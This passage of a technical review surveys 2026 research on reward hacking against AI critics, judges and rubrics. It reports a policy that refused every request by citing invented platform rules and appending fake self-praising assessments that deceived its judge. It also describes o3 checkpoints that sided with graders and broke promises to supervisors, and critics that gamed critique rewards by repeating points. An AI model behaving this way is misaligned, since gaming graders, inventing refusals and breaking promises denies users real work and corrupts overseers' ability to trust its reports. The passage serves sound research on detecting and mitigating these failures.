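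Instead of using a fixed list, researchers can train a model to look for weaknesses. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rewards a "Hacker" policy for exploiting a frozen reward model and trains an "Auditor" to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A Hacker trained to exploit rewards for code also became more sycophantic, although it wasn't rewarded for sycophancy. This kind of search can find patterns that nobody thought to list, but it doesn't show how often the policy in the real training run would produce them.

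Exposure also predicts only the first takeover, because it describes the policy before training. In two of the runs with two planted patterns, the critic passed a lone symbol 69 per cent of the time and a stock opening phrase 86 per cent of the time. The symbol was more common and took over by step 40 in both runs. At the start, the critic passed about a fifth of all outputs, so both patterns did better than average. Once most outputs were the symbol, the average pass rate approached 69 per cent, and only a pattern with a higher pass rate could still gain. The opening phrase had a higher rate, and it replaced the symbol in both runs by step 300. Its exposure before training was 1.5 in one run and 1.2 in the other, lower than that of any pattern that took over first.

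Six runs had a second takeover of this kind, and in every one the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. A developer could therefore use exposure to predict the first loophole and false-positive rates to list candidates for the next. But the second pattern can take over only if the policy is still producing it. In the run where claims of expertise took over, the critic accepted unsupported assertions of a proof more often, but these had disappeared from the policy's outputs and never returned. If the critic is frozen, its false-positive rates need measuring only once, but the policy's outputs change throughout training, so the developer would have to sample them again at intervals.

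## What changes when the critic is stronger or reasons before it judges

Developers can try to remove a critic's weaknesses by choosing a larger model, or one that reasons at length before it gives a verdict. They can't tell from the reward whether this works, because the reward rises in both good and bad runs. Researchers therefore compare the reward with scores from a gold-standard judge kept out of training, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. In this design, a widening gap between the two is a sign of reward hacking.

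### Training on one judge and measuring with another

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design for scalar reward models because human labels would have cost too much. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and had it choose the better output in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices and used the proxies to train a policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the difference in size is meant to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture completely.

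As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning closely follows

gold score = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Under this formula, the gold score falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaked. Larger proxies have a lower β, so the peak comes later and is higher. More training data for the proxy also helped. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance and acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

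They also considered a proxy equal to the gold score plus random noise. Under fairly general assumptions, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. The gold score did fall, which suggests that the proxy had errors the policy could exploit, like the systematic false positives that did the most damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

Researchers still compare the scores of proxy reward models with those of a larger gold model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. But the gap between the scores reveals only errors that the gold model does not share.

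### Critics that reason first

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the design to language-model critics in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored outputs from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as critics.

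Some of the critics, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score immediately. The others, with up to 8 billion, learned to reason first, by imitating the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score. These reasoning critics then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold score and ŝ is the critic's. A critic that is three points off earns 0.89, and one that returns no valid score earns −1. This stage mainly taught the critics to finish their answers in the right format.

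Liu and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter critic without reasoning and a 4-billion-parameter critic with reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on 738 held-out outputs. The first scored 87.8 and the second 85.9 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is reported here on a scale where 100 is perfect.

The researchers then used the critics to train three small policies on general instructions, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. With critics that did not reason, most policies reached the maximum reward of 9, but every policy's gold-standard score collapsed by the end of training. Larger critics delayed the collapse, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning critics, the reward also approached the maximum, but the gold-standard score rose with it, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

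A Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning critic stopped doing what users asked, although the gap alone suggested that the reasoning critics had solved the problem. The researchers discovered this by reading the policy's outputs. It refused each request by citing a made-up platform rule that banned exactly that request. It also wrote a false sign that the response had ended, followed by an assessment that praised the refusal as correct. All 100 outputs that the researchers inspected used this strategy. For example, when a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success, the policy refused, and gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented ban as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

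The judge's instructions already included warnings against manipulative outputs, added after some appeared in preliminary runs. With further rules aimed at this particular strategy, gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent on its creative-writing questions, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. It scored only 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the two policies trained from Qwen models did not match its results.

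A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning critic that compared outputs in pairs, scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts. It added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them, so GPT-4.1 marked down the competing answer for ignoring them.

### Why the gold standard missed it

Liu and colleagues varied the critics to find out what had kept the gold-standard score high.

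| Critic | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning imitated, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
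| 8B, reasoning imitated, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Mixed, lower on average |
| 8B, reasoning imitated, about 40 tokens | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |

How often a critic agreed with the gold standard did not predict how the policy trained against it would turn out. The 8-billion-parameter critic that developed its own reasoning agreed as often as the 4-billion-parameter critic that imitated gpt-oss-120b, yet training against them produced opposite results. Reasoning before the verdict was therefore not enough, because the critic also had to learn its reasoning from the gold standard and reason at length.

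Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a critic's reasoning may be essential. The outputs also suggest a less encouraging explanation for the high gold-standard scores. A critic that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, will probably make the same mistakes, so a policy that learns to exploit them will score well with both. The other critics had weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b did not share, so it could expose them. If this explanation is right, the high scores reflect shared errors more than better training.

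GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, so its failure doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would have failed too. A gold standard is more informative the less it has in common with the training critic, but someone still has to read a sample of the outputs.

### A stronger critic with a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, and changed only the critic that applied the rubric. The weak critic was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b. They also used a panel of judges from three developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

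Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the critic had just begun to give credit, and asked the panel about the same answers. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the critic newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 8 of them, the rate is 40 per cent.

| Training critic | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
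|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak critic, most of the new credit the policy gained was for things it had not done. Some of this undeserved credit probably arose by chance, because a critic with inconsistent verdicts on a criterion will sometimes switch from no to yes. Such switches would also make up a larger share of new credit once real improvement had slowed. But scores on an outside benchmark, HealthBench, confirmed the harm in the medical runs. The policy trained with the weak critic peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong critic was still improving at the end. Policies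 with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak critic just as much.

The two critics made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 per cent of the 53,447 cases, the critic gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion asks for a bridge's opening year and its designer, a summary might get full credit for the year alone. In 35 per cent of cases the critic credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related point, or just the right topic, instead of the specific point required.

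The strong critic here is the same model that Liu and colleagues' policy thoroughly deceived. The result may be better this time because it is harder for a refusal to meet specific criteria than to earn a high overall score. The length of training may also matter. In Liu and colleagues' study, the gold-standard score rose sharply only after 700 steps or more, and the medical runs ended at about step 450, although steps in the two studies are not the same size.

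Asking three large models to check every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and calculated how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric, this difference shrinks and the measure rises. Within each run, the measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak critic, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when the panel's reward had peaked. These results are compatible with Moya and colleagues' proof that training records cannot reveal wrong passes, because the measure uses answers that the policy writes when it can see the rubric, and the records don't contain those answers.

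### When the rubric is the problem

A policy can also exploit what a rubric leaves out, even if the critic applies the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's models compare answers from the medical policy before and after it was trained with the strong critic. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

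The rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. Such a rubric for a long article about the bridge might award points for the opening year, the designer and the cost, but deduct none for an invented collapse. During training, the policy met more of the first kind of criterion (42.5 per cent, up from 27.6) and slightly fewer of the second. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

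A stronger critic reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. When the researchers replaced the weak critic with the strong one, the loss of overall quality, measured without a rubric, fell from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The improvement on HealthBench is consistent with these losses because HealthBench also uses rubrics, which put about three quarters of their weight on things an answer should contain.

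### Policies that side with the grader

A policy may learn reward-seeking, which is more general than exploiting a particular critic. A reward-seeking model infers what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 because stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

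Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to help the user behave identically whenever grader and user want the same thing. The researchers therefore created a conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and manuals, according to which graders reward one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

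grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the user prefers it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognise the test or disbelieve the prompt.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap grew during the run, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gaps changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

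The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and leaders who wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9 per cent of the time when they described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted tasks finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

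The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. When the researchers checked the method on a model they had trained to favour users, the model appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of the four tests. They attribute this to the model's weak training, but the method might also overstate how much models favour graders. Such a bias, if constant, would not explain an increase between checkpoints. The documents described an automatic code grader, so the experiment doesn't establish how policies respond to a critic that reads and writes prose.

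It also doesn't establish that Liu and colleagues' policy had an internal model of its judge, since trial and error could have produced the same refusals. But if policies do become reward-seeking, a stronger critic offers only limited protection. A policy that does exactly what a good critic rewards will get full reward, so training puts no pressure on its motive to change. The good behaviour may stop where the policy expects no critic, or a weaker one.

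### Debate as help for a weak judge

A developer can help a weak judge instead of replacing it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answers a question and defends its answer, and a second instance of that model says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the verdict. The paper compares this with "consultancy", in which the judge reads only the defence. The questions came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

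They scored the judges by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for correct answers, does the same for incorrect ones, and averages the two. Debate raised the score in three of five pairs of models:

- by 14.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro
- by 15.7 points for Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6
- by 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions, for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judging a 122-billion-parameter one.

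It made no significant difference for a smaller Qwen pair or for gpt-oss-20b judging gpt-oss-120b.

Where debate helped, it cut the false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the false-negative rate roughly unchanged. If a judge's errors were random, this would raise Youden's index by 0.07 to 0.10 and strengthen the reward signal. The policy should also have fewer false positives to exploit.

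The successful pairs differed from the others in that the objecting model was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the objections itself. When gpt-oss-20b heard only the defence, or saw the answer alone, it verified the answer in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. After hearing objections, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and otherwise mostly summarised what the other models had written. With five pairs, these two conditions are only a plausible hypothesis about what makes a pair succeed.

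Most of the benefit came from the first objection. Leaving out the later rounds changed at most 6 per cent of verdicts in the successful pairs, so a single independent critique could replace the whole debate and use less compute.

Elasky and colleagues tested only the labelling of answers and did not train a policy on the verdicts. A policy trained this way could learn to write answers that mislead both the objecting model and the judge. The study also offers little guidance on essays or advice, where a judge can't check an objection by running code.

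### Repairing the rubric before training

Debate doesn't add criteria that a rubric lacks. Two projects from October 2026 try to find the missing criteria by looking for flaws in each rubric before the policy can exploit them. In RubricArmor (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Rubric Armor*, 2026), one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses credit and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

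The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0 per cent for the best earlier method. Accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer.

Yang and colleagues also trained three policies on the repaired rubrics, and these had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The advantage was often small. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers without a rubric, their lead over the best alternative was 0.3 to 1.5 points after a correction for length. GPT-4.1 judged all of these comparisons, and Liu and colleagues' results show that a policy can score well with GPT-4.1 by deceiving it.

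Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, let a model write both the training tasks and their rubrics. An adversary then writes an answer that scores as high as possible while being as useless as possible, and the same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. On a scale where meeting all the positive criteria scores 1, the honest answer must score at least 0.20 higher than the adversary's. Nearly 99 per cent of the original rubrics failed this test. When a rubric fails, the system adds criteria that favour the honest answer, and the task goes into training after at most two repairs.

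In one medical task, an answer gave an 82-year-old patient one point for age on a stroke-risk scale instead of the correct two. It also recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without enough information to justify it. The original rubric missed both errors. After the rubric was repaired, the average reward for the policy's answers to this task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

On HealthBench Professional, a test with rubrics written by physicians, a 9-billion-parameter policy scored 53.3 per cent with the full method and 42.4 per cent when it trained on unrepaired tasks and rubrics. Most of that gain came from using feedback from training to improve how the model wrote tasks and rubrics, since a version that did only this, without the adversary, reached 50.6 per cent. A 27-billion-parameter policy gained 12.4 points from the full method and also improved on legal, financial and scientific tasks.

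The rubrics could still be exploited after the repairs. The repairs reduced the useless answer's average lead over the honest one from 0.43 to 0.01, but the honest answer moved ahead on only a third of the tasks. After the first repair during training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that blocking one pattern during training let another take over within 20 steps.

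Dai and colleagues also classified by cause 12,147 cases in which the answer that scored highest on the rubric lost a comparison made without it. In a third of them, the answer contained false or unsafe content that no criterion penalised, and in 29 per cent it benefited from loosely worded criteria. A missing reward for good content accounted for at most 1 per cent. But about four fifths of the criteria added in the repairs rewarded good content, so the repaired rubrics may still have the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Dai and colleagues did not compare the trained policies' answers without a rubric, the test that exposed the problem in the earlier study.

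## Correct verdicts given for wrong reasons

Rewarding a policy only for its final answer works fairly well in maths, because a bad method rarely produces the right number. But a critic usually has only two verdicts to choose from, so it can easily be right by luck. Suppose a critic compares 100 pairs of answers, finds the decisive fault in 60 of them, and picks at random in the other 40. It will be right about 80 times, and about 20 of those correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

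A shortcut that beats chance is a bigger problem than random guessing, because a critic that guesses receives less reward on average than one that finds the real fault. If the better answer also has the tidier formatting in 80 per cent of pairs, a critic that looks only at formatting is right as often as the critic above, and receives the same reward, without checking any facts.

### How often the reasons are wrong

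*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often critics reach correct verdicts through flawed critiques. The study used HelpSteer3, a collection of paired answers with human preferences and the raters' written reasons, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each critic's critique with the raters' reasons. The critique was flawed in 44 per cent of correct verdicts from RM-R1, a trained critic with 7 billion parameters, 34 per cent of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26 per cent of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. When models solved maths problems, a correct answer almost never came with invalid working.

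In one example, two answers explained the causes of the French Revolution. The human rater preferred the first because the second wrongly blamed the revolution mainly on the king's weakness. The critic also preferred the first, but wrote that both answers were factually correct and that the first was better structured.

"Flawed" here means that the critique had too little in common with the human one, which is only a proxy for being wrong. The researchers checked this proxy on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Comparing the main points of the two critiques gave the right label for 92 per cent of them. Using a model as a meta-verifier, by asking it directly whether the critique was correct, gave the right label for 73 per cent with Gemini and 27 per cent with GPT-4o mini. With so few examples, the proxy's true error rate could be well above 8 per cent, so the figures for individual critics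 are rough.

The researchers then paid critics for their reasons as well. A wrong verdict earned 0 and a correct one earned 1, plus a bonus if the critique was similar enough to the human one. Only about 36,000 of their 164,000 training pairs had human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the bonus for the rest and kept updating it as the critic changed. The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter critic's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4 per cent. (The paper prints 64.8, but its seven scores average 63.4.)

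The effect on a policy was larger. One copy of a policy trained with this critic, and another trained with a critic rewarded only for its verdicts. Four judge models from different developers preferred the first policy's answers in 52 per cent of comparisons and the second's in 39 per cent. The first policy's answers were also shorter, so length doesn't explain the preference.

### Counting the human reasons a critic finds

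A single similarity score doesn't show which reasons a critic missed. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduced a finer measure called Rationale Consistency. The team used GPT-5 to split each human explanation in a sample of HelpSteer3 into separate points, dropping vague statements and repeats, and kept the examples with three to seven points. The critic lists its five most important reasons before giving a verdict. Another model then scores how well each of the critic's reasons matches each human one, from 0 to 1.

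Each reason can count towards only one match, so a critic can't cover several human points with one broad remark. If S is the highest total score that any such pairing achieves and H is the number of human reasons, then

Rationale Consistency = average of S / H over all examples

This is a form of recall, the share of human reasons that the critic found.

In one example, a user asks for advertisements for something called "Tips", with the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress, and a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred the second of two answers and made four points. The first answer leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and goes over 100 characters, while the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second answer and made every point except the one about hashtags. The smaller o3-mini reached the same verdict but made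 none of the four points. It praised the second answer for its emojis, its clear labels and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but didn't check whether the first answer kept to the limit.

o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 for consistency. A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60 per cent of a critic's reasons were false, because the critic may name real faults that the human left out, and five reasons can't match all of a list of seven. The measure can also miss false reasons, since a false reason lowers the score only if it takes the place of a true one.

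The choice of matching model made little difference, as scores from a Qwen model and from DeepSeek-R1 were almost perfectly correlated. The ranking of critics was also similar on 207 creative-writing examples for which other annotators supplied the reasons (a rank correlation of 0.85).

### Multiplying the two rewards

To train critics, the Qwen team multiplied a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict:

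reward = average precision of the reasons × (1 if the verdict is correct, 0 if not)

Average precision is higher when the matches are near the top of the critic's list. At each matched reason, it takes the share of the critic's reasons up to that point that match a human reason. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the critic matches three of them, in positions 1, 2 and 4, the score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/4, or 0.69. If the same three matches were in positions 3, 4 and 5, the score would be 0.36.

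Under this rule, a correct verdict with no matching reasons gets a reward of 0, just as a wrong verdict does. The bonus in the earlier study would still give it a reward of 1. The table compares critics trained with the product as the reward to critics trained with the verdict alone. RM-Bench tests whether a critic detects subtle errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench tests difficult knowledge and reasoning. The last two columns give a policy's scores on Arena-Hard-V2 after training with the larger critic.

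| Critic and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy, hard prompts | Policy, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% | not tested | not tested |
| 14B, verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% | not tested | not tested |
| 30B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| 30B, verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% | 21.2% | 69.1% |

Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 12.6 per cent on hard prompts and 41.1 per cent on creative writing, so most of the improvement occurred whichever critic was used. The 7-point advantage in creative writing is well outside the margin of error, but the 2-point advantage on hard prompts isn't. Liu and colleagues' policy scored highly on the same benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, by deceiving the judge, so the creative-writing result would be more convincing if human readers confirmed it.

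Training on verdicts alone made the critic's reasons worse. Its Rationale Consistency fell from 25.1 to 21.1 per cent on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9 to 16.8 per cent on creative writing, while its reward for verdicts rose almost exactly as it did for the critic trained on both verdicts and reasons. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other grew from 18 to 62 per cent. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the critic stopped checking evidence because cues that took less effort to use earned nearly the same reward.

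With the combined reward, consistency rose to 37.2 per cent on HelpSteer3 but only to 25.3 per cent on creative writing. The HelpSteer3 figure is partly a result of training on the measure itself. Judging by the creative writing figure, much of the improvement doesn't seem to carry over to other kinds of text, although the combined reward still avoids the decline.

### When a good critique differs from the human one

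Both methods use a human explanation as the standard for a good critique. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *Judging the Justification* that a valid critique can differ from the human one, and that a critique similar to the human one can still rest on false claims or incomplete reasoning. Human explanations are also expensive to collect. Their method, DeCert, uses human labels for the verdicts but scores each critique on three questions that can be answered without a human explanation.

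- **Soundness**: Is the evidence accurate, and do the conclusions follow from it? DeCert breaks the critique into claims and checks each one. A conclusion is only as reliable as the weakest claim it depends on.
- **Coverage**: Does the critique address the issues that matter? A separate model lists up to six important issues without seeing any critiques, and DeCert matches them one to one with the critique's claims.
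- **Decision support**: Do the verified claims justify the verdict, even if everything the critique left out favours the other answer?

DeCert defines soundness more narrowly than this report has so far, because it scores decision support separately. For general questions, it gives correctness and following instructions a weight of 0.30 each, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a critique establishes that answer A is better on correctness and following instructions, but doesn't mention completeness or clarity. In the worst case, A loses on both of the unmentioned criteria, so its margin is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and the decision support score is (1 + 0.20)/2 = 0.60. If the critique had established only that A was more correct, the worst-case margin would be 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 and the score would be 0.30.

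The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so a zero on one question makes the total zero.

A physics question shows how this scoring separates critiques that reach the same verdict. Light takes about 6.62 hours to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A gets this right, while answer B divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying and gets about five minutes. Two critiques from the same 8-billion-parameter model both prefer A. One identifies the conversion error and scores 0.98. The other calls "about 5 minutes" factually correct and prefers A mainly for its presentation. It scores 0.49 overall, with full marks for decision support because its stated conclusions favour A, but only 0.23 for soundness and 0.50 for coverage.

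Sun and colleagues tested what each score detects by damaging 2,000 critiques in three ways and counting how often the score fell by more than 0.05.

| Change to the critique | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

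The combined score also fell for 16.5 per cent of critiques when the researchers added a true advantage of the losing answer, and for 20.5 per cent when they added true but irrelevant details. These are false alarms, and the first kind could make critics less likely to mention the losing answer's strengths.

Coverage is the weakest part of DeCert. The method still needs a reference to measure it, but uses a list of issues written by GPT-4o mini instead of a human. On 500 examples with human-annotated issues, GPT-4o mini found only 29 per cent of the issues the humans had identified, and 32 per cent of its own list matched theirs. Some of its other issues may have been valid, which is the same objection Sun and colleagues raise against human references.

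The researchers also used DeCert's scores to select training examples. They sampled eight judgements for each comparison. When all eight were correct, they paired the highest-scoring critique with the lowest-scoring one and trained the critic to prefer the first. Adding about 3,000 such pairs to training on verdicts raised the share of comparisons that a Llama critic got right in both response orders from 39.1 to 42.6 per cent on JudgeBench and from 46.7 to 52.9 per cent on RM-Bench. Part of the gain may come from having more training data. The trained critic's reasons also matched human reasons more often, although its training included no human reasons.

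### How critics gamed the reward for critiques

Rewarding critiques gives the critic something new to exploit. When Wang, Wang and colleagues first measured similarity to human critiques by recall, their critic learned to list many points, because each one was another chance to match a human point and wrong ones weren't penalised. Its benchmark scores fell even as its reward rose.

The researchers switched to the F1 score, which also penalises points that match nothing. In longer runs the critic learned another exploit, repeating the same points many times. Its critiques became extremely long and its reward kept rising, while its verdicts got worse. Presumably the model that compared the critiques counted each repeat as another match. The researchers instructed that model to check for repetition first.

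The Qwen team's one-to-one matching stops the critic from raising its score by repeating a reason, but average precision still lets it gain by adding guesses at the end of its list. A guess there that matches nothing doesn't lower the score, and one that happens to match raises it. The team set no limit on the number of reasons during training.

Dropping the verdict from the reward didn't work either. When the Qwen team rewarded only the reasons, the critic began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. DeCert has faced less optimization pressure, because Sun and colleagues scored a fixed set of critiques before training. A critic rewarded with DeCert's score during training would have thousands of chances to find claims that DeCert's checkers wrongly accept.

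### Does the reasoning affect the verdict?

The measures above assess what the critique says, so they can't show whether it is faithful. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit, even though they changed some of the answers and found that the critiques usually changed to match.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for influences on judges' decisions other than the quality of the text. They use "rationalisation bias" to mean that a judge systematically gives plausible explanations that don't reflect what led to its decision. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries in which the same language model had written both summaries. The models judged the pairs with and without labels saying that a language model had written one and an older summarising program the other. Two people checked 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of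 them ties.

Without labels, Mistral-7B preferred the first summary in 550 of 1,000 comparisons. When that summary carried the language-model label, Mistral preferred it every time. Across the five judges, the labels shifted 29 to 51 per cent of verdicts towards the summary with the language-model label. The texts hadn't changed, so any explanation of those verdicts that mentions only accuracy or fluency is incomplete.

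Asking the judges to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency didn't stop the labels from changing their verdicts. The shifts were larger, at 55 to 71 per cent, but this is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because these judges had called most unlabelled pairs ties and so had more verdicts left to shift. With labels, four of the five chose the favoured summary less often than when they answered directly.

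The third method worked much better. The judge first wrote notes with quotations from the texts, then scored the summaries using only those notes, and gave its verdict last. Labels shifted at most 1 per cent of verdicts. However, these judges called 82 to 94 per cent of unlabelled pairs ties. That was appropriate here, but the test therefore gives little evidence of whether they would notice a real difference.

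It is also unclear what the judges were responding to. Uninformative badges changed many verdicts too, so the presence of a label may have mattered as much as its content. The paper also gives contradictory accounts of what happened when the researchers swapped the labels.

A policy in training can write longer and more confident text, though it can't attach external labels to its outputs. Tapwal and colleagues tested the effects of length and confidence by padding one summary with redundant sentences or making its tone more assertive. These changes moved 4 to 11 per cent of verdicts towards the altered summary when the judges answered directly, 8 to 14 per cent when they reasoned by criteria, and at most 2 per cent when they wrote their notes first. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be noise.

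A more direct test is to remove the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to train a critic that checks users' messages against a list of safety rules. For each rule, AdaGuard decides whether to reason before it outputs "violation" or "compliance". Whenever it reasons during training, the researchers also sample a verdict without reasoning on the same message and rule, and the reward depends on both verdicts.

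| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0, or +0.8 for an easy case |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

Another model rates the quality of AdaGuard's reasoning, and a good rating can multiply the reward by up to 1.5. To prevent gaming, this bonus doesn't apply when the verdict would have been right without reasoning. Otherwise AdaGuard could receive a reward of up to 1.5 for well-written but unnecessary reasoning, compared with 1.0 for correctly skipping it. Well-written reasoning doesn't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict either.

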